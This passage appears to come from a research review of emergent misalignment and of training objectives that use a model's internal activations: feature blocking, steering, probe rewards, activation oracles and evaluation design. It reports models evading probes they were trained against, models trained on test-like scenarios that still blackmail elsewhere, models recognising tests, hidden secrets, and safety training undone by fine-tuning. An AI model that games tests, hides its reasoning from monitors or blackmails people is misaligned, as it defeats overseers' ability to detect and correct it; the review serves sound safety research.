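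The prediction used the last of 64 layers and summarised each activation by its strength along 150 random directions. It is therefore not evidence of a persona direction or of anything in the middle layers. The activations may encode only the topic, since a question about making money quickly gives more opportunity for harmful advice than one about dinner guests. Activations from the base model, before any chat training, predicted the scores about as well.

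In a second experiment, which included the middle layers, Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the activations for the training prompts, then tried to reconstruct the changes for the test questions from the main directions of that change. The reconstructions were closer at layer 32 than at layer 64. Test questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed in more similar ways. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity at layer 32, but only 26% at layer 64.

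The spread of fine-tuning's effects from training prompts to new questions is thus clearer in the middle layer than in the last. But this result fits the rival explanation at least as well as the persona explanation, since overlap between prompts is enough to produce it without a persona.

### How robust the effect is

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have overstated how robust emergent misalignment is. The team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered within about 40 safe examples, and then resisted becoming misaligned again during the second round of risky advice.

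The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. Earlier work had linked a sudden change in the LoRA weights to the onset of misalignment, but the researchers found no consistent match between this change and the model's behaviour.

Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in safe answers that Rao and colleagues had generated, not in the datasets that earlier studies used. Correcting the difference removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment, which Rao and colleagues also reproduced. The reply is fair on this point. The length result undermines claims about lasting repair, and the lack of a jump in the weights undermines the idea of a sudden switch, but neither is evidence against directions that researchers have tested by intervention.

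Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible. Misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it.

If so, strengthening a bad character can't be the easiest way to learn the task in every model, or at every stage of training. But misalignment that appears late may still be compatible with the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the training loss. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 late in training, when the task looks almost learned, would then add as much misalignment as a fall from 2 to 1 at the start.

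The explanation based on the author's intentions also depends on the security-course control, which didn't reduce misalignment in Nadaf's own model. After training on plain insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version. Only a more sensitive measure, based on the first training step, showed a difference in the expected direction.

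*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired almost every bad dataset with one that had the same prompts and format but harmless answers. The harmless versions caused little misalignment, with one clear exception, Ministral 3 14B trained on secure code. This suggests that the misalignment generally comes from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning on the subject alone.

Results for human-written data are less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad human answers caused barely more misalignment than training on good ones, and that this misalignment came with incoherent text and little activity in the toxic persona feature. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on chemistry answers from an online forum, even the most upvoted ones, though the most downvoted caused more. The persona mechanism is therefore best supported for synthetic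 bad advice.

Adding Nadaf's directions to an untouched model makes it misaligned even if fine-tuning rarely does, so doubts about how often the effect occurs matter less for the steering results. Those doubts matter more for the claim that fine-tuning tends to strengthen these directions, and for the finding about shared heads, which rests on three training runs on one small model.

### Where the shift takes place

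Researchers can read and alter the shift in the middle layers, but this doesn't show that the shift originates there. Most of the studies chose their layers in advance. Wang and colleagues and the OpenAI follow-up used an SAE from one middle layer, so they couldn't have found a stronger feature in another layer. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions at nearly every depth, as one would expect if the residual stream carries the change forward.

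Haseeb and Tahir measured the shift in all 36 layers. It was largest at 67% of the depth in the medical and financial models, but in the sports model it was very slightly larger in the last layer than at 67%. They then searched for heads only before the 67% point. The head outputs they replaced could reflect changes made in still earlier layers, and they say that their choice of layer doesn't identify where misalignment first arises.

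The best comparison between depths comes from preventive training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found that blocking features at layer 20 of 32 prevented misalignment much better than blocking them at the last layer, though misalignment returned with longer training. This suggests that the last layer alone isn't responsible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the middle layers from that of the early layers that feed them.

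A direction can also matter somewhere other than where the weights change. When Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along the persona directions but did not restrict the activations, misalignment was about as common as without the restriction (26.6% against 26.7%). Similarly, DPO made GPT-2 less toxic but barely changed the toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues had found.

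## Training objectives applied directly to middle layers

Most training shapes the middle layers only indirectly. The loss is computed from the output, so different internal changes can lower it equally well. In the two-layer network with weights 0.5 and 0.2, the input is 1, the output is 1.8 and the target is 2. Raising layer 1's weight to 0.667 gives 1.667 × 1.2 = 2. Raising layer 2's weight to 0.333 gives 1.5 × 1.333 = 2. Both changes reduce the loss to zero, but only the first changes the value between the layers.

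A developer who cares which solution training finds can add a term computed from the activations at some layer $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}(h_\ell)$$

Suppose the internal term is the squared change in the value between the two layers. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, this term is (1.667 − 1.5)² = 0.028 for the first solution and zero for the second. The term has no gradient for layers after $\ell$, because they don't affect $h_\ell$, so those layers can still change in any way that reduces the output loss.

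Researchers have used a model's internals in training in several ways, and some leave the loss as it is.

| Approach | What happens during training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a feature | The loss rises when chosen features move in an unwanted direction | BLOCK-EM |
| Add or remove a direction | The developer alters the activations and keeps the ordinary loss | Preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning |
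| Match representations | The loss falls when texts with the same meaning have similar activations | Cross-lingual alignment |
| Move representations away | The loss falls when activations for harmful text leave their original direction | Representation rerouting |
| Reward a probe's reading | Reinforcement learning uses the probe's score as a reward | Reinforcement learning from feature rewards |

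### Blocking selected features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu developed BLOCK-EM to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad advice or insecure code, one subject at a time. During training, they penalised changes in 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at layer 20 of 32 (63% of the depth). They chose these features in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned one copy on bad financial advice without protection, which made it broadly misaligned. They ran this copy and the original model on 44 prompts and compared the average activation of each of about 131,000 features. They kept the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
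2. They steered with each of these features. Pushing the original model the way fine-tuning had moved the feature should cause misalignment, and pushing the misaligned copy the opposite way should reduce it. They ranked the features by these effects and kept up to 80.
3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining feature and recorded its largest effect while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The 20 best features formed the final set.

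During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. Let $z_k$ be the strength of feature $k$ in the model under training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its strength in the frozen copy. $\mathcal{K}^+$ contains the features that rose with misalignment, and $\mathcal{K}^-$ those that fell. The penalty for one token is

$$\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}^+} \max(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}^-} \max(0,\; z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2$$

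Training averages this penalty over the answer tokens, multiplies it by $\lambda$ and adds it to the ordinary loss. Suppose a feature in $\mathcal{K}^+$ has a strength of 0.5 in the frozen copy. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.9, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.3, the penalty is 0. For a feature in $\mathcal{K}^-$, the same two changes would give penalties of 0 and 0.04. At $\lambda$ = 13,000, a penalty of 0.16 on every token would add 2,080 to the loss, which strongly discourages changes in the penalized direction.

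The 20 features found with financial advice also worked for the six other subjects. Setting $\lambda$ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across those six, relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task, which was to give bad advice, fell by only 4.14% in relative terms.

Stronger blocking can make more answers incoherent. In the financial experiment, 40% of answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, 21% with $\lambda$ = 1,000 and 2.8% with $\lambda$ = 100,000, but at the highest setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing layers 21 to 32 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence, perhaps because the later layers could no longer adapt to work around the penalty. All these rates come from 29 test prompts that the researchers had not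 used to choose features.

The choice of features mattered. Blocking 20 random features had no effect, and blocking the 20 that had changed most helped only partly, so the steering tests provided useful information beyond the size of the change. Randomly swapping features between $\mathcal{K}^+$ and $\mathcal{K}^-$ also weakened the method.

The advantage of layer 20 over the last layer, layer 32, is less certain because the SAE for layer 32 came from the base version of Llama, while the one for layer 20 matched the chat model. The layer 32 SAE's worse fit may explain some of the difference.

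### How the misalignment came back

Most of these runs made one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes with $\lambda$ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model had not simply reactivated the blocked features.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. First, the SAE might no longer fit the model. It still reconstructed layer 20's activations well, which makes a general misfit unlikely, although good reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning. Second, the layers after 20 might have learned to produce bad answers from harmless activations. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen, so it didn't require changes in them.

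An activation-patching test showed that the later layers weren't sufficient to cause misalignment either. As the misaligned model wrote each token, the researchers replaced its layer 20 activation with the original model's. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, although layers 21 to 32 kept their new weights. Whatever produced the bad answers was therefore already present at layer 20.

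The remaining explanation, the third, is that layers 1 to 20 learned to produce misalignment through directions the penalty didn't cover. Repeating the feature search on the misaligned model found 20 features at layer 20 that could still cause or repair misalignment, though less strongly than the original set. Blocking a larger set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. The persona vector experiments also found several directions that promote the same trait, so a short list of features may never cover them all.

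### Adding or removing a direction during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with persona vectors, adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. The vector supplies a shift that training would otherwise have to produce, so the model itself changes less. In the earlier example, a bad medical answer has a score of 3a + b, where a is the movement along a general "bad adviser" direction and b is the movement along a direction specific to medicine. Training has to raise the score by 10. If steering supplies a = 3, the score is already 9, and the smallest change that adds the last point is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. When the steering stops after training, the model has moved 0.3 along the general direction, compared with 3 without steering.

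The medical score is then only 1, so the model has barely learned the narrow task either. This drawback should be smaller when the data also teaches something useful, because the vector supplies only the trait.

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite and removes the unwanted direction from the activations while the model trains. In the example, a then contributes nothing, so b has to rise to 10. After training, the medical score is 10. The financial score, which depends on a and a feature specific to finance, is still 0, so the model has learned the narrow lesson without the broad one. Nadaf used this kind of intervention to remove persona directions during fine-tuning, and the result shows that a real network may not learn the narrow lesson either.

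In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, argues that such an intervention has to be very robust if the model can learn the task only by defeating it. If another solution fits the data, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution less attractive than that one. Nanda considers this much easier, and reports that concept ablation seems to work to some extent.

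In the example with one subject, the sum of squared changes is 10 with the general direction and 100 without it. With eight subjects, each with its own specific feature, the sum is about 11 with the general direction and 800 without it. The broader the bad data, the more the sum falls if training results in the model using the general direction again.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with preventative steering, steering after training, a penalty on changes to the output probabilities, and training prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour. BLOCK-EM gave the best balance between preventing misalignment and learning the task. They ran the comparison themselves and did not include concept ablation, so it doesn't settle which approach is best.

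### Matching activations across languages

Internal losses can also make activations more similar. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) wanted models fine-tuned on a task in a few languages to perform it in others. "Alignment" here means giving translations similar activations and is unrelated to a model's values.

They worked with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and first tested whether a sentence's average activation could pick out its translation from a set of candidates. Across 35 languages, this worked best in the middle layers. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the accuracy, so they alternated it with steps that minimised a contrastive loss. For a sentence $s$, its translation $t$ and a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of candidates,

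$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_s, h_t)/\tau)}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{B}} \exp(\cos(h_s, h_v)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates. Suppose the translation has a cosine similarity of 0.8 and two unrelated sentences have 0.2 each. With $\tau$ = 1 the loss is 0.74, so training keeps pulling the translation closer and pushing the others away. With $\tau$ = 0.1 it is only 0.005, because the translation already stands out clearly.

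For their main task, the models learned to extract details such as dates and places from short commands in five languages, and were tested on 15 others. In Llama, the extra contrastive loss at layer 16 of 32 raised accuracy at finding translations, averaged over layers, from 39.4% to 73.2%. The main-task score on the 15 new languages rose much less, from 60.2 to 61.7. The five of these languages included in the contrastive training gained 3.8 points on average.

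Qwen's results raise doubts about the explanation. On the same task, the internal loss raised its score on new languages by 1.8 points but failed to make translations easier to find from its activations (20.9% before and 20.5% after). When the task was translation, the loss made translations far easier to find, but the quality of Qwen's own translations hardly improved.

| Layer with the extra loss (Llama) | Extracting details, new languages | Translation into new languages |
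|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.6 |
| 8 | 58.0 | 80.1 |
| 16 | 61.7 | 80.7 |
| 32 | 62.0 | 80.2 |

Applying the extra loss at layer 8 gave worse results on extracting details than using no extra loss. Applying it at the middle layer had no clear advantage over the last layer in average scores, but it spread the gains more evenly across languages. It also made translations easier to find in several earlier layers as well, whereas the loss at layer 32 affected little beyond that layer.

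The method doubles the computation needed for fine-tuning. Liu and Niehues found that it takes less computation to train the contrastive part separately with LoRA and average its weights with those of a model already tuned for the task. This kept 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained on new languages. On a harder task with longer texts and structured output, the contrastive loss lowered the score on the languages used for fine-tuning by 1 point, perhaps because it compares whole sentences and the task depends on details within long passages.

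### Moving harmful representations away

Representation rerouting, the 2024 method behind circuit breaking, pushes activations apart. On harmful text, it penalises any positive cosine similarity between an activation and the original model's. On ordinary text, it penalises any distance between the two:

$$c_1 \max\big(0, \cos(h, h^{\text{base}})\big) \;\text{ on harmful text}, \qquad c_2\,\|h - h^{\text{base}}\| \;\text{ on ordinary text}$$

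If the original activation for a harmful request is (1, 0), an activation of (0.6, 0.8) has a penalty of 0.6 before weighting, and (0, 1) has a penalty of 0. Later layers learned to continue harmful text from activations near (1, 0), so they should fail to continue it from (0, 1).

The loss only trains the activation to move away from its old direction, so the network may keep the knowledge it needs to return to it. That may be why O'Brien and colleagues could undo circuit breaking just by fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. This result and the return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM both suggest that an internal constraint that holds during one round of training can fail in the next.

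### Rewarding what a probe reads

Some behaviours are hard to train because a training signal is hard to get. For example, checking every factual claim in a long answer requires a person or a large model to search the web, which is too expensive for reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes as a cheaper signal to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B.

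The researchers started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false and judged attempts to correct the false ones. They then trained four probes to reproduce these judgements from Gemma's activations. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. The other two score how well the model corrects or retracts a false claim.

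When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to decide whether to keep, correct or retract it, and then write a response. The reward is the product of three scores: how readable the response is, whether it is on topic, and the relevant probe's score. A zero on any of them makes the reward zero, so a high probe score can't make up for an off-topic response.

During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. The model under training, $\pi_\theta$, writes a response $y$, the frozen copy processes that text, and the probe $p$ scores the frozen copy's activations. In simplified form, the reward and the training update are

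$$r(y) = p\big(h^{\text{base}}(y)\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The weights $\theta$ do not appear in $r$, so no gradient passes through the probe. Suppose training rotated the model's activations from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but left its text the same. A probe that looks at the first number would change its reading of this model from 1 to 0. Its reading of the frozen copy would stay at 1, so the rotation would bring no reward. The model can raise its reward only by writing different text.

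### What the 58% reduction consists of

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model.

- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 disappear because the corrections and retractions become part of the answer, and the model reads them as it continues writing.
- 13 disappear because corrections and retractions resolve false claims that the model has already made.
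- 42 remain.

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model writing on its own. The rest require running the probes while it answers, and reaching 58% also requires generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and choosing among them with the reward probes. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, reports that the untrained model achieves a 24.9% reduction when corrections are in its context. Reinforcement learning may therefore account for only about 10 of the 35 points. Much of the system's benefit comes from interrupting the model when a probe detects an error.

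The corrections also made the model more cautious. Its answers averaged 59.1 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 for the original model. Without corrections in the text, the trained model made almost as many claims as the original, so making fewer claims doesn't explain the 10%. Most standard benchmark scores moved by a point or less, but the MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, so the company's report of no loss on these benchmarks is nearly right.

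Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had judged every response. But the same Gemini procedure both labelled the probes' training data and measured the final hallucination rate, so if Gemini consistently mistakes some kind of false claim for a true one, the probes would learn the mistake and the evaluation would miss it. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

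The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen one, but training lasted only 360 steps. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a longer test, inspired by *Features as Rewards*, that used a frozen model to reward less harmful answers. In Llama, the average size of the activations stayed within 3% of the original, but probes lost more accuracy in Mistral's last layers. Freezing the scoring model protected the probe, but with extended training the answers still turned into useless text that scored as harmless, either long moralising passages or repeated refusals.

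Probe rewards are also spreading to tasks unrelated to safety. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes on a frozen model to score answers against written criteria. The labels for the probe that supplies the reward cost about $2.43.

### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers want to reserve interpretability tools for testing models rather than training them. A model's activations might reveal that it behaves well only because it has learned what its trainers reward, unless training has also taught it to produce reassuring activations. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called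 training on the output of such tools "the most forbidden technique".

Nanda replies that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that researchers don't yet know whether activations are a worse proxy than outputs. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons, may be easier to specify using activations. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

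One critic, commenting on Nanda's post, argues that researchers who train on behaviour can still check the activations afterwards, while those who train on activations may have nothing deeper left to check. Nanda replies that there are many tools for studying internals, and that one may still work when another breaks. The critic also worries that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it does damage, which the critic thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

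Models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites work in which this kind of training produced either evasion or real improvement, depending on the set-up. The LessWrong post *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* suggests that the outcome depends on how far a model can disguise the relevant features without damaging its own reasoning, and on how strongly training pushes it to have those features.

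### Evidence on whether probes survive

Probes can lose accuracy even when training doesn't use them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Researchers who find that probes get worse after probe-based training therefore need to compare the result with ordinary training before attributing the decline to the method.

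Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of choosing DPO training pairs for Gemma 3 1B. They had the model generate five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. In one run, they used a probe at layer 20 to select the least toxic reply as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. In the comparison run, they selected the pairs with a separate classifier applied to the text. The table shows the share of toxic replies after training and how well newly trained probes could detect toxicity. Detection is measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

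| What chose the answers | Toxic replies | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced toxicity from 23%. Toxicity stayed much more readable after the probe-based runs, the opposite of what critics would expect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model needs to keep representing toxicity to learn the probe's preferences. A simpler reason may be that the probe was used only to choose the pairs before DPO began, and the loss contained no term that rewarded a change in the probe's reading. The researchers ran each method only once and describe the results as noisy.

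They also tried adding the probe's toxicity score directly to the loss during supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, with gradients passing through the probe. This helped very little, as the share of toxic replies still rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes detected toxicity about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found larger distortions when gradients passed through the probe, and a low loss in that work could reflect unusual activations instead of better behaviour.

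The evidence so far favours not passing gradients through the probe. It is less clear whether developers should retrain the probe as the model changes. Nanda expects regular retraining to make the method more effective but more dangerous, because it would push the model away from any representation that a probe can read. If the probe is frozen, researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen and continuously updated probes, both linear and nonlinear, and measures detectability as well as behaviour.

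Toxicity and false claims are also favourable test cases, because researchers can check for them by reading the text or searching the web. Deception may not be checkable in either way, so if training against a deception probe made both the probe and its replacements fail, researchers might have no independent way to notice.

### Choosing what a model learns from each example

Goodfire's plans go beyond rewards to "intentional design", which its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, proposes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers would inspect what each training example would teach a model and decide which parts to keep. In the essay's example, ordinary training on a text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate teaches both the arithmetic and the voice.

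To separate them, McGrath computes how strongly the loss gradient at each token points along each SAE feature's direction $d_k$, weighted by the feature's strength $z_{t,k}$, and averages over the tokens:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,k}\,\langle d_k, \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}\rangle$$

Features for pirate speech and for arithmetic both get large scores, so a developer could block the pirate features and keep the arithmetic ones. But McGrath warns that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the network learns the voice another way. Nadaf similarly found that preventing weight changes along persona directions left misalignment almost unchanged.

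McGrath writes that other ways of modifying the gradient have held up in Goodfire's experiments so far. He doesn't describe these methods or give results for them, and the company has a commercial interest in their success, so this is much weaker evidence than the hallucination experiment. McGrath takes the critics' main objection seriously and suggests using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, in training and keeping slower, more flexible ones for testing. He concedes that tools from the two groups could still fail together if they share assumptions about how networks represent concepts.

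### Training a model to stay readable

An internal loss can also be used to preserve the information that monitors need. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, calls this decodability supervision. Small linear classifiers read a chosen layer during training and predict facts about the text, and the model learns to make their job easier:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_\phi\big(h(\theta), y\big)$$

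Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the next-token loss, $\phi$ is the classifiers' weights, and $y$ is the facts to keep readable. In Pythia-160M, these facts were whether each word in a chosen set was present and which token it was. New probes, not used in training, detected 64 such words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model trained without the extra loss. The next-token loss rose by about 0.01, or 1% in perplexity, which could be due to chance. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20, or 15% to 22% in perplexity.

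The new probes were essential to the test. In an early version with 512 words, the training classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes found nothing readable. Dingeto fixed this by giving the rare positive cases more weight. Probes fitted at one stage of training and then frozen also went out of date quickly, falling almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was still there, and a linear map plus a constant shift between the old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy.

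This model is small, and the presence of a word is much simpler than a value. The labels were also correct, because a program can check whether a word appears in the text. To keep dishonesty readable in the same way, developers would need reliable labels for when a model is lying.

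## How behavioural and internal tests judge a training step

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be more honest, and it then lies less often on a test. The model may have become more honest in general, or it may only have learned how to handle that test. A behavioural test measures what a model does in the situations its designers included. An internal test can detect a change that hasn't yet appeared in behaviour, but the change may have no effect on behaviour. With either kind of test, the developer also needs a second copy of the model for comparison, trained in the same way except for the part of training being tested.

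### What behavioural tests measure

The easiest behavioural test to run is a forced choice, such as the scenarios in which Tice and colleagues offered a model an aligned action and a misaligned one. It is simple to score and has a known baseline from guessing, but a model may not act on the option it picks. Open conversations are closer to ordinary use, but they need a grader, usually another language model, whose mistakes affect the score. In an automated audit, one model makes up situations, talks to the model under test and looks for bad behaviour. An audit can find failures that nobody wrote a test for, though Kutasov and colleagues point out that theirs still covers a finite set of failures.

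Any of these tests can use held-out situations, meaning ones unlike the training data. A good score is evidence that the training generalised only if the test does this. A model with a perfect score may still fail occasionally. For example, a model that blackmails someone in 3% of cases has about a one in twenty chance of blackmailing no one in 100 runs.

The format of a test question can determine whether a training step appears to have worked. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. The models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

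### Training on data that resembles the test

Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Sonnet 4's harmful actions by training it on test-like scenarios, but the reduction did not carry over to held-out automated audits. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. For example, if a model misbehaves 20% of the time in every kind of situation, a test of one situation gives a fair estimate of the overall rate. If training then lowers the rate to 1% only in the tested situation, the test understates the overall rate by a factor of about twenty.

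Claude generated new scenarios for the training, so a search for copied test questions would probably have found nothing. Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on these scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic didn't train on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

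A model might also do well because it recognises that it is being tested. Asking the model can't rule this out, since a deceptive model could lie. This is one reason researchers look at activations.

### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

The simplest internal test subtracts the activations before training from those after it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this at the middle layer for 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions $j$:

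$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

They decoded each average into tokens and also used it to steer the tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary". When steered, this model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake recipe.

The 33 models in the study had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and each had learned something narrow, such as false facts, bad advice or a secret word. An agent built on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and steered text, and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that had 50 prompts but not the tokens or steered text identified it for 39%.

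Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data worse. Two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift was overfitting.

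Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removes the traces. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training examples weakened them substantially, and with 80,000 web texts the steered output was close to normal. The likely reason, according to the LessWrong post *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, is that a strong constant shift is no longer the best solution once unrelated text is present from the start. However, mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

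Ordinary chat training left few or no detectable traces, so narrowly tuned models are poor stand-ins for broadly trained ones. Researchers like narrowly tuned models because the intended effect of the training is known exactly. But a method that uncovers such a model's hidden subject may only be detecting a constant shift that broad training doesn't produce. Some evidence on emergent misalignment has the same problem. The experiment on shared attention heads used models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and the 33 included models trained on the same three subjects. A direction found in one of these models may mix a character trait with a constant shift towards the subject it was trained on.

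The traces are also not evidence that fine-tuning acts mainly on the middle layers. Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. *Diff Mining* identifies what fine-tuning taught by comparing only the models' output scores, again on unrelated text.

### Systems that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers have trained, with LoRA, to answer questions about activations. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. Early in the network, Karvonen and colleagues add the activation $v$ to a placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

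$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracles were trained on about a million examples, using activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the network's depth. The tasks were answering questions about system prompts, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after an activation's position in the text.

They then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. When versions of Gemma 2 9B hinted at a secret word without stating it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For versions of Llama 3.3 70B that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat, an agent using the oracle averaged 2 out of 5, a score that corresponds to naming the subject of the advice without noticing that the advice was bad. The oracle was never trained to express uncertainty,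 so it also answers when it has little information.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question, so the researcher can't give away the answer in the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one model to write a short text $z$ about an activation $h$, and another, $R$, to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises $\|h - R(z)\|^2$. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

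This objective doesn't require the text to be true, and the texts often contain false details. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable, and so are general themes. Dingeto audited a public autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one claim at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, although the reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where chance is 0. The 2% is a lower bound, because the check also misses information that the activation contains.

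A training step is easier to judge if the same tool can read the model's activations before and after it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that autoencoders could read lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models without being retrained. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of four models.

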